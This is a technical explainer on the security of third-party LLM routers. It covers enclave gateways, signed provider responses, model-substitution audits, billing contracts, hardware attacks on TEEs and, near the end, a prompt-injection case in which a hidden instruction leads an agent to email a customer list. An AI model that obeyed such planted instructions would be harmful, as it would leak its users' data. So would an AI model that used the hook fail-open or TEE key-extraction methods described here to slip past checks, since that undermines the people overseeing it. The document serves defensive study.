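5. The client confirms that the log contains the manifest, and that nobody has rewritten the log since the client last looked.
6. The client "pins" the measurement, so that its sidecar accepts no other.

The log makes it hard to secretly give one customer a special version, because the sidecar rejects any version that isn't in the log. A dishonest log operator could still show different contents to different customers. A single client can't detect this, so the scheme relies on outside witnesses who compare what they see.

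Reading the code is the least certain step. The part of AEGIS that handles readable text has 851 lines in five files. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for a similar open-source gateway from OpenGradient. Xie and colleagues tested whether coding agents could do the reading by planting ten violations of the security rules, one at a time. Claude Code found all ten. OpenAI's Codex found eight, missing a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a case where the host controlled the model named in the request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

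These results are encouraging, but they come from ten faults in a minimal test program. An operator hiding a back door would try to make it subtle, and one of the faults Codex missed concerned where prompts go. The 851 lines don't include the enclave toolkit, the base system or the build tools. Someone has to audit those too, although one audit can serve every user of the same versions.

Most updates don't require the client to repeat this work, because changes to billing or sign-in happen on the host and don't change the measurement. When the enclave's program does change, a client can skip the rebuild and accept any measurement signed with a key it already trusts. But the client is then trusting the operator's release process, and LiteLLM's release process failed in October.

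### What the operator can still learn

The confidentiality claim for AEGIS takes the form of a guessing game. The operator chooses two prompts, and the client secretly sends one of them. If both prompts produce the same visible traffic, the operator should do almost no better than a coin toss at guessing which one the client sent:

**|Pr[β′ = β] − ½| ≤ negl(λ), provided that L(b₀) = L(b₁)**

Here *b₀* and *b₁* are the two prompts, *β* is the client's secret choice and *β′* is the operator's guess. The term *negl(λ)* stands for an amount that quickly becomes tiny as the security parameter *λ*, roughly the strength of the cryptography, increases. *L* is the leakage, meaning everything the operator is allowed to see:

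- the sizes of the request and answer, including the size of each encrypted piece
- when the pieces arrive, whether the request succeeds and whether the enclave retries it
- the caller's gateway credential
- the provider, its network address and the account used
- the number of tokens

The proof assumes that the hardware works, that the encrypted connections are secure, and that the enclave's program reveals nothing beyond *L*. The last assumption rests on tests and reading the code, since nobody has yet produced a computer-checked proof that the program satisfies it.

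Xie and colleagues cite an attack that shows the leakage is a real weakness. It used only the sizes and timing of encrypted traffic to work out the length of each token in a streamed answer, then reconstructed text from those lengths. They point out that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because all the traffic passes through the operator's machine and the operator can use its own provider accounts to generate examples for training the attack.

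The enclave could pad every piece to a standard size, and the operator couldn't turn the padding off without changing the enclave's measurement. AEGIS doesn't pad pieces yet. Padding would still leave the token counts visible, because the host uses them for billing.

The model provider reads the whole prompt, as it would without a gateway. One of the three destinations in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a gateway and could also read the text sent through it. A client that wants to hide its prompts from the model's operator too can use a service that runs the model in an enclave, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute or Tinfoil, but it can then use only the models that the service hosts. Another gateway, Portcullis, masks sensitive fields before the provider sees them and restores them in the answer, but this rewriting can break tool calls.

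### How AEGIS performed

Xie and colleagues tried the four classes of router attack on an ordinary router, where all four worked, and on AEGIS, which blocked them all.

| What the operator tries to do | Why it fails against AEGIS |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool call | The host handles only encrypted answers |
| Replace a package in an install command with a malicious one that has a similar name | The enclave passes package names through unchanged |
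| Tamper only after a trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests | The host can't tamper at any time, so a trigger doesn't help |
| Copy secrets from the traffic | The host never receives the readable request body |

The designers also had the host specify an unknown provider, and the enclave refused it. When a provider's reply contained a redirect to an attacker's server, the enclave passed the redirect back without following it. The designers ran these tests themselves, and a different attacker might try something they didn't think of. Still, the results follow fairly directly from the design, as long as the hardware keeps the operator out.

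AEGIS adds little delay to ordinary requests. Xie and colleagues measured the delay by connecting AEGIS to a local stand-in that answered immediately, which avoided variation from real providers.

| What they measured | Median added delay |
|---|---:|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| The same relay as an ordinary program | 3.7 ms |
| Difference due to the enclave boundary | 2.0 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
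| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |

Opening a new session adds another 12 ms. With real providers, all 100 requests to each of the three services succeeded, and median response times were between 902 and 1,175 ms, so an extra 5.7 ms would be hard to notice. The 183 ms delay for large requests matters more to a coding agent, which resends its growing conversation each time, but it is still much shorter than the model's own response time in these tests.

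### Larger enclaves and later checks

OpenGradient's gateway runs much more inside the enclave, including provider selection and payment. It supports more providers than AEGIS, hides users' network identities, and issues signed receipts that a customer can check later. However, its code is harder to audit. Because the gateway transforms requests, attestation also can't show that the provider received exactly what the client wrote.

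According to Xie and colleagues, clients of that gateway verify the enclave only after receiving an answer. By then, a client that finds a problem has already sent its prompt to the wrong program. The check also takes several manual steps, so a client could get one wrong and believe it had verified more than it had.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* describes a larger enclave that selects routes and builds provider requests, but the client still verifies the enclave before sending anything. Each client keeps its own list of acceptable enclave measurements. The operator can announce a new version, but can't add it to a client's list.

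That design also keeps routes and prices out of the measured image, since they change more often than the code. The enclave receives them later as signed policies and combines them with the client's own limits. A measurement identifies the program but not the route a request took, so signed routing records have to show the route. The prototype completed 30 live streaming requests on Nitro Enclaves, which shows that the design can work but is too small a test to establish much about reliability.

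| Design | What runs in the enclave | When the client verifies it | Who can read the prompt outside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | A relay that leaves the body unchanged | Before sending | The provider |
| OpenGradient's gateway | Provider selection, payment and request conversion | After receiving an answer | The provider |
| Evidence-bound gateway | Route selection and request conversion | Before sending | The provider |
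| Model service in an enclave | The model and its server | Before sending | Nobody, if the enclave holds |

For a coding agent that uses one or two providers, AEGIS is the easiest design to check and the least likely to interfere with tool calls. A company that changes providers often would need a new AEGIS image each time, so it may prefer the evidence-bound design and accept a longer audit.

### When the statement is genuine but the connection isn't

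An attacker who has the private key behind the enclave's TLS certificate can read a client's traffic even if every check described so far passes. The attacker forwards the enclave's real statement to the client and uses the stolen key to complete the connection. The certificate hash matches because the certificate is genuine.

Cocos AI, a system for running AI in enclaves, had this flaw in versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2. CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) rates it 7.5 out of 10, or "high". In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) formally analyse seven ways to link a statement to a connection during the TLS handshake. None of them prevented this kind of relay, not even combining a nonce with the server's public key. They recommend attesting after the handshake instead, and including a secret that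 only the two ends of that connection share.

Researchers disagree about how likely such a key theft is. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, sets aside software bugs and argues that stealing the key from a well-designed system would take physical access to the machine. Sardar and colleagues reply that poor random numbers could also make a key predictable. They cite a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Their example shows that physical access isn't always necessary, but not that anyone has obtained a gateway's key this way. AEGIS also relies on a nonce and a certificate hash, so its protection depends on the enclave's private key staying secret. Adding a secret from the live connection would be a sensible improvement.

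### Attacks on enclave hardware

All these designs assume that the processor keeps the operator out. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, as does the evidence-bound design. In 2025, researchers showed that such attacks can be cheap.

The researchers exploited the way current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some of that protection to support up to 1 TB.

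The attack described by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, works as follows:

1. The attacker inserts an interposer, a device that records memory traffic, between a memory module and its slot. Building the whole recording setup cost the researchers less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment.
2. The attacker modifies the operating system so that the data of interest passes through that module.
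3. Before the enclave signs something, it stores a table of known values in memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of each one.
4. While signing, the enclave reads entries from the table in an order that depends on a secret number. The attacker recognises the encrypted entries, works out the number and uses it to recover the signing key.

On fully updated Intel machines, this gave the researchers a key that let them forge attestation statements. A dishonest gateway operator with such a key could run a program that records every prompt and still send the sidecar a statement with the expected measurement, and none of the client's checks would reveal the fraud.

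Chuang and colleagues ran a chat interface for language models without any enclave protection, and it still passed attestation. The interface was built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia graphics processor in another computer as their own, and they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

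Two related attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on older DDR4 memory. WireTap also builds a dictionary of encrypted values. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory, which lets an attacker read and change protected data.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the newer attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but still says that such attacks are out of scope. For the two DDR4 attacks, Intel (2025) said it didn't plan to issue a CVE, so a company that tracks only CVE numbers could miss them. Intel also said that a memory integrity setting on some newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans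 no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption with an update.

The vendors' argument is reasonable for a guarded data centre, where the customer trusts the owner to control physical access to the machines. It doesn't help a client that chose enclaves because it distrusted the operator, such as someone who buys access from an unknown reseller that owns its servers.

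Some attacks need no hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each processor's attestation keys from this seed, with a different key for each firmware version so that old, vulnerable firmware can't pass as new. The attacker must have full control of the server's software and be able to replace its firmware, as an operator who owns the server can.

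Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then found that the fuses storing the seed were protected against reading but not writing. Each fuse starts as 0, and software can permanently change it to 1. The researchers could set one fuse, restart the machine and check the derived key. If the key changed, that bit had been 0; if not, it was already 1. After repeating this for all 256 bits, an attacker knows the seed and can forge a statement for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed, but that does little to help a client who can't tell a forged statement from a real one.

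Another software attack, Fabricked, also begins with malicious firmware on the host. According to Tom's Hardware, the firmware skips two calls that should lock the processor's internal memory routing, so the attacker can change the routing after SEV-SNP is active.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Platforms it reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Outside the threat model; no CVE planned |
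| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Outside the threat model; Intel suggests an integrity setting on some newer processors |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through forged Intel statements, Nvidia's confidential computing | Outside the threat model; AMD plans no mitigations |
| Attack on EPYC Milan, May 2026 | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | AMD considers no action necessary on the seed extraction |
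| Fabricked, 2026 | Control of the host's firmware | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD issued updates, according to Shen and Qin |
| Code execution on AMD's security processor, August 2026 | Physical | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Outside the threat model, but AMD released mitigations anyway |

The last row, from AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), shows that vendors sometimes act on a problem even when it is outside the threat model.

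The AEGIS and evidence-bound prototypes both ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which none of the attacks in the table targeted. A gateway operator who rents a server from Amazon normally can't open it to insert an interposer. The client still has to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and signs the statements. Many companies can accept this easily because they already trust Amazon with other data and know much less about the gateway's operator.

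### Proving where the machine is

Because physical access matters so much, a client should also want to know who has the machine. Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. An operator could advertise a gateway in a well-guarded data centre but run it on a server at home.

Sakurai proposes a fix called TEE Anchor. A cloud company or other organisation issues a signed certificate for each of its machines, containing its processor's unique identifier. The client performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation statement matches one of these certificates. An attacker who steals a key from their own processor can still forge statements, but the vendor's certificate ties that key to a processor the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check took about 5 ms in tests on Intel's systems.

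Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are a similar scheme for its own processors. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations instead jointly manage a registry of processors and their locations. This may suit participants who don't trust one another, but each new machine needs costly checks and a majority vote.

Zero trust doesn't allow a client to trust a machine for its location alone, but these schemes can use location as one piece of evidence among several, since the client still checks the program and the connection. A certificate can't rule out a dishonest employee, though. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so even brief access inside a trusted data centre could be enough. A client of an unknown reseller should therefore insist on a machine that an established cloud company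 vouches for, and keep its most sensitive prompts off the gateway.

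## Can a client prove which model answered and that nobody changed the answer?

A client that can't verify an enclave has to judge a gateway by its responses. Suppose a developer requests Claude Opus 5 through a reseller's router and receives a tool call that installs a package. The developer wants to know whether the model produced that exact tool call, whether the model was Opus 5, and whether the router used a provider and price the developer had agreed to. Each of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a router can pass on a cheaper model's answer unchanged, or call Opus 5 at the agreed price and then alter a command in its answer.

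TLS doesn't settle any of these questions, because the developer's connection ends at the router. Blake Crosley points out that mutual TLS and pinned certificates have the same limit. They confirm which router the client reached, but not what the router did with the answer.

### Checks on the developer's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three client-side defences that need no help from the router or the provider. Crosley reports the results, which all come from samples the researchers generated with scripts.

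The strongest defence was a gate that inspects shell commands before the agent runs them. It blocks any command that downloads from a domain, or installs a package, that isn't on an approved list. The gate blocked all 500 samples in which a router had replaced a command and all 500 in which a router had swapped in a malicious package. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, all downloads from mirror sites missing from the list. At that rate, a developer whose agent runs 200 commands a day would see about two false alarms.

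The gate is much weaker against an attacker who knows its rules. In another test, such an attacker got past it every time, for example by hosting the malicious file on an approved domain.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, with no original to compare it against. It flagged 89.0% of the plain injections but only about half of the subtler ones. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, or about 13 a day for the same developer, who would probably start ignoring the warnings. With false alarms limited to 1%, screening caught 43.5% of the plain injections and almost none of the swapped packages.

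The researchers also tested an append-only log of requests, answers and router addresses. After an attack, the log helps the owner work out which sessions and passwords passed through the router, but it doesn't stop the attack. It records answers only as the client received them, so it can't show what the model originally produced.

Installing the gate correctly matters as much as its rules, because a gate with fail-closed rules can still fail open. In Claude Code, the natural place for the gate is a hook, a script that runs before each tool call. Crosley notes that Claude Code stops the call only if the hook explicitly refuses it. If the hook crashes or times out, the call goes through the normal permission process, and an agent that approves everything automatically will run it. A mistyped path in the settings file turns the gate off without warning. The hook should therefore refuse anything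 it can't interpret, and the company should check that the hook runs.

Coding agents' own protections can't be relied on to catch a changed answer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that four popular agents stopped none of the malicious tool calls that a router added, under any of the permission settings tested. In the settings with automatic review, the review requests went through the same router, which could change the reviewer's verdict as easily as it changed the answer. When the researchers sent reviews straight to a model provider, the reviewers blocked between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls.

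An approved list of domains and packages blocked only 31% to 44% of the calls in that study, compared with 100% in Liu and colleagues' test. That study's samples were more varied, and some, such as a deliberate bug in the code, involved no download or installation. A company should use both defences and send reviews over a separate connection with a separate key, though a reseller's customer may have no provider account to send them to.

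Clients also need to enforce their own limits on tools by refusing a call to any tool that the request didn't allow, whatever caused the call. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 third-party routers in October 2026, and four of them returned tool calls to requests that had turned tools off. The official services never did this in the same tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the routers had added the calls, the model had ignored the setting or a format conversion had gone wrong.

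Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and set-up requests. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that about 2% of routers inject code, since at that rate a sample of 20 routers has about a 65% chance of including none that do. One of the routers that Liu and colleagues identified began injecting code only after it had handled 50 requests, so a short test can't show that a router is safe.

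### Answers that the provider signs

None of these checks can compare an answer with the original, because the client never sees the original. A signature from the provider would provide the missing link:

1. The client sends its request with a nonce.
2. The provider generates the answer and signs the important parts with a private key that the gateway doesn't have.
3. The gateway passes on the answer and the signature.
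4. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key before it runs any tool call.

Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign the model's name, the tool's name, the tool's arguments, the reason the model stopped and the client's nonce. They compare the idea to DKIM, a system that lets mail servers check which domain sent an email. For a coding agent, the arguments matter most because they contain the command it will run. The nonce stops a gateway from replaying a tool call that the provider signed for an earlier request.

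That list doesn't include the prompt. A gateway could forward the client's nonce with a different prompt, and an honest provider would sign the resulting answer. The signature therefore also needs to cover the request.

If the complete answer is signed, an honest gateway's rewriting breaks the signature, just as it does when a whole request is signed. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents sign-c, a system that signs only the fields an agent executes. It first puts those fields in a standard form, so changes to spacing or field order don't break the signature. A small program on the developer's machine checks each answer and signs outgoing requests.

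In the researchers' tests, Sign-c rejected every altered answer and none of the 694 honest ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model typically took 17.8 seconds. That delay is clearly acceptable, but the evidence on false rejections is weaker. With 694 honest answers tested, the true false rejection rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. The honest changes in the tests were limited to spacing and field order, but gateways also reassemble streamed answers and translate between providers' formats, which the tests didn't cover. The signing program ran on the researchers' own gateway because no provider took part.

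Sign-c also leaves ordinary text unsigned. A gateway could still rewrite the explanation a developer reads before approving a command, though it couldn't change the command.

A dishonest gateway could remove the signature, so sign-c's local program records which routes should have signed answers and treats a missing signature as a failure. The provider's public key also has to reach the client through a channel the gateway doesn't control, or the gateway could supply its own key.

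*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a broader format that covers requests, streamed answers and honest rewriting. The client can mark a signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one should return an error. The gateway could remove this instruction before it reaches the service, so the client still has to reject unsigned answers itself. The client also chooses which parts of the request the signature covers. These can include fields the client omitted, so that a gateway can't add them without detection.

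A coding agent may act on part of an answer before the rest arrives, so AEX links the pieces of a streamed answer in a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, each step is:

**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(i ‖ Cᵢ))**

Here *Cᵢ* is the *i*-th piece of the answer, *H* is the SHA-256 hash function and *‖* joins two values. The starting value *h₀* comes from a hash of the request. If someone changes, removes or reorders a piece, every later value changes. The provider signs the last value and can also sign intermediate ones so that the client can verify a tool call before the answer ends.

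If a trusted gateway has to rewrite an answer, it signs a receipt that links the version it received to the version it sent. The client can then follow the chain of receipts back to the provider. But AEX allows no intermediate signatures on a rewritten answer, so the client can't verify any of it until the answer is complete. A company that wants its agents to act on verified tool calls before then would have to give up rewriting.

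Even a perfect signature doesn't protect a password in the prompt, because the gateway reads the prompt before the provider signs anything. Guan also notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that nobody used a hidden prompt, or that the provider ran a particular set of model weights.

### Which providers sign their answers

When Liu and colleagues published their study in April 2026, they knew of no major provider that signed tool calls. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks for a way to prove that an answer came from OpenAI, and none of the replies name an existing one. One commenter objects that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some belonging to other companies, and that copying a secret key to all of them would be risky. The developer suggests a separate signing service with tighter access, which seems reasonable.

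Some smaller services do sign their answers. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every answer from its EigenAI service, covering a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. The documentation mentions no client nonce, so a gateway could replay an old answer to the same prompt. It also defines the output as the answer's text content, which is separate from tool calls in the format it uses. The signature would therefore help prove what a model wrote, but a coding agent also needs signed tool calls and protection against replay.

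Documentation for Phala, another service that hosts models, describes signed receipts with hashes of the request and the answer, so verification also fails if a gateway reformats either one. Customers of the largest providers shouldn't count on either kind of signature yet.

### Testing which model answered

Without a signature, a client can judge a model only by its answers. Wu and colleagues checked whether routers that advertised GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 performed as well as the official services. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and that cheaper models often get wrong. They asked each question five times through the router and five times through the official service, then compared the shares of correct answers.

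A router failed the test for a model if the difference in performance was large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers called a difference "confirmed" if it exceeded 20 percentage points and passed a standard statistical test, and "suspected" if the evidence was weaker. Neither label establishes that the router used another model.

Seven of the ten cheap routers failed for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. That pattern could be chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't choose the routers at random. Some individual gaps were far too large to be chance. On the Opus 5 questions, for example, one cheap router scored 41% and the official service scored 100%.

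A poor score can have other causes. In an early trial with the official service, Opus 5 got 6 of 40 answers right when the researchers told it to refuse questions it couldn't answer, and 20 right after they removed that instruction. A router that adds its own instructions could lower the genuine model's score in the same way. Another router failed the test only because its answers included 29 refusals of harmless questions, compared with one from the official service.

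One result does suggest that a router substituted models. According to some of its answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, while other answers to the same question were correct. This would happen if the router sent part of its traffic to an older model.

Results also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 router-model combinations had switched between passing and failing. Nobody measured how often the official service would switch when compared with itself, so some of these switches may be noise.

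Partial substitution is the hardest to catch. The researchers simulated it by mixing a cheaper model's answers with the official service's answers. The table shows how often their test flagged a substitution.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
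| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A router that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would almost always pass. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that replacing a small share of answers appeals to a dishonest service because it saves money and leaves most answers genuine.

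Other audits have found similar problems. The method in *KBF* (2026) caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled test without a false alarm on 16 genuine models. It then flagged 7 of 28 models offered on six router platforms. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that appeared in 187 research papers. About 46% of the endpoints tested in that audit failed an identity check. If those failures reflect real substitutions, some published results describe the wrong model.

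A test can also flag a change in settings as a change of model. Honest providers choose how random a model's answers are and what default instructions it gets, usually without documenting these choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured the effect on one test. The test flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes in randomness, but it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed. Such a flag doesn't prove that the model was replaced, though a customer who paid for high effort might still want to know about the change.

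Detection also depends on when the substitution happens. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model brought in partway through a conversation can pick up the earlier model's recognisable habits from the text so far. A router might also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate or leave a router, but a pass is weak evidence that the router is honest. A client that relies on testing should repeat the tests at irregular times, compare each round with fresh answers from the official service, and include questions from its own work.

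### A contract for the route and the price

A router can call the right model and still overcharge. Wu and colleagues sent identical requests to the routers and the official services, and five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official services did. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, but two routers reported 4,416. The routers may have added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count.

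The researchers could see the account balance at only one of these five routers. That router's charges matched its own token counts to the cent. Cached input accounted for nearly all of the surplus the researchers had seen on Astra and made up about 29% of the Astra bill. A customer who checked the bill against the price list would have found nothing wrong.

The enclave-based gateway in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, by Wang and Tian, lets the client set the terms in advance. Once the client has verified the enclave, it supplies a contract with five parts:

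**C = (R₀, R, F, k, h)**

- *R* is the set of permitted routes. Each route specifies a provider, a model, an account with that provider and a web address.
- *R₀* is the set of routes on which the gateway may start.
- *F* lists the permitted fallbacks, and which failures allow each one.
- *k* is the maximum number of attempts.
- *h* is a hash of the agreed price list.

The contract separates *R₀* from *R* because a client may accept a route only as a backup. In Wang and Tian's example, the gateway must start with route A and may use route B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout.

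| What the gateway did | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Yes | A is a permitted starting route |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Yes | A timeout permits the move to B |
| B succeeded without an attempt at A | No | B isn't a starting route |
| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | No | Only a retriable failure permits the move to B |
| A timed out, then B's provider and model succeeded at another address | No | The contract doesn't permit that address |

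An ordinary list of approved providers would allow the third and fourth cases because it would include both A and B. The difference matters if B is a cheaper model or a company that keeps prompts for longer.

The gateway's operator has a signed policy in the same format, and the enclave allows only what both documents allow, so the operator can narrow the client's terms but can't widen them. Suppose the client permits routes A, B and C, up to three attempts, and a move from A to B after a timeout or a rate-limit error. The operator permits A and B, up to two attempts, and the same move after a timeout or a server error. The gateway may use A and B, make up to two attempts, and move from A to B only after a timeout. If the two price lists differ or the two documents have no starting route in common, the enclave refuses the request before it contacts any provider.

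The enclave also stops using fallbacks once it has sent the client any part of an answer. If the provider fails after that, the request ends unconfirmed. The client never gets an answer that combines output from two models, but it may have to start again.

When an answer is complete, the enclave signs a closing record. It contains every attempt and its result, the provider's token counts, the charge, a hash of the answer, and hashes of the request, the policies and the prices. The client then makes these checks:

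1. It checks that the signing key belongs to the enclave it attested.
2. It works out again what both policies allow and compares this with the recorded attempts.
3. It recalculates the charge from the token counts and the agreed prices.
4. It hashes the answer it received and compares the result with the record.
5. It marks the request as confirmed, so that nobody can use the same record to confirm it twice.

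The charge in step 3 follows this formula:

**β = [λᵢ(nᵢ − n꜀) + λ꜀n꜀ + λₒnₒ] / 1,000,000**

Here *nᵢ* is the number of input tokens, *n꜀* is how many of those came from a cache, and *nₒ* is the number of output tokens. Each *λ* is the matching price per million tokens. Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens, at prices of $3, $0.30 and $15. The charge is (6,000 + 2,400 + 7,500) / 1,000,000, or $0.0159. The gateway's operator can't add tokens to the count because the enclave receives the count directly from the provider. The operator also can't add a hidden prompt, because the enclave writes the request to the provider.

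Wang and Tian compared the system with a gateway that forwards readable text. With one request at a time, the system added 0.442 milliseconds to the time within which 95% of requests finish. At its peak, it handled 10,650 requests per second, about 79% of the ordinary gateway's 13,500. These tests ran on a single Apple computer with a simulated provider and no enclave, so they measure the slowdown from the protocol but not from the enclave.

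All 30 requests in the live test succeeded, but a system that fails on 5% of requests would still have about a one in five chance of doing as well. Each contract in that test permitted only one route, so the researchers tested fallbacks only with simulated failures.

The closing record creates a small privacy risk because the gateway's operator stores it and can read its hashes. Someone with a short list of likely prompts could hash each one and check for a match, much as an attacker can confirm a guess by timing a shared cache.

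The operator can also withhold the record. The client can display the answer as it arrives, but an agent should wait for the record before it does anything irreversible, such as deleting data or making a payment.

The contract also depends on the enclave's hardware, since an attacker who can forge attestations can forge the records. It does not cover what happens at the provider. The record shows that the gateway requested Opus 5 from a particular provider, but the provider chooses which model to run and counts the tokens.

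## What can a verified identity not tell you about a prompt or tool call?

Suppose Dana asks her agent to summarise a supplier's proposal and email the summary to her manager, Lee. Someone at the supplier has hidden an instruction in the proposal for any AI reading it to email the customer list to the supplier. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and produces a tool call to send the list.

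Every identity check passes. Dana's token is genuine, her agent proves it holds the right key, and the delegation record correctly names them both. If the provider signs its answers, that signature is valid too, because the model produced the tool call and nobody altered it in transit. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that current mechanisms authenticate a token or certificate, so an agent can prove its identity and act outside its mandate a moment later.

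### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The attack on Dana's agent is a prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the problem arises when developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, then treat the answer as if there were a firm boundary between them. Current models enforce no such boundary because they only predict the next token from all the text so far.

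Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original confused deputy, a compiler with permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to write to it, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

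Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file.

Dana's agent is in the same position as the compiler. The supplier can't read the customer list, but the agent can because it acts with Dana's rights. The agent is harder to fix because the compiler had separate code for its own statistics and the user's output, while a model processes Dana's request and the supplier's text together.

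David C therefore recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that injected calls do no harm under a version of this rule, in which the system withdraws, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, every tool that an injected instruction could call. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of an email that tells a summarising agent to fetch an attacker's web address with the user's secret attached. The system withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, so the call fails.

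For Dana, the rule protects the customer list but also blocks her email to Lee, because the agent has to read the proposal before it can send a summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks like this, where untrusted text has to lead to an action, as the deepest open problem for such defences.

### Authorising each tool call

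A less drastic approach leaves the email tool available and has a program outside the model check each call before it runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a user may do something from whether it is relevant to the declared task. The program should also check whether the data may go to the call's destination. The table applies all three questions to calls the model might attempt after reading the proposal.

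| Proposed tool call | May Dana do this? | May this data go there? | Does it fit her request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the summary to Lee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give the supplier an administrator account | No | Not applicable | No |
| Email the customer list to the supplier | Yes, she can read the list and send email | No | No |
| Email the summary to the supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email Lee a summary that falsely praises the supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

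Checking only Dana's rights stops the administrator account and nothing else. The false summary passes every check, and Narisetty and colleagues confirm that controls on actions don't help when the harm is in the text. Lee should read the proposal before signing anything.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system that checks calls in this way:

1. The model proposes a tool call and states its purpose.
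2. A policy engine checks the agent, the stated purpose, any steps that must come first, and where sensitive values such as a payment's recipient came from.
3. If everything passes, the engine signs a short-lived token for that action. In the banking example, a payment token allows one call and expires after 30 seconds.
4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token and forwards the call.

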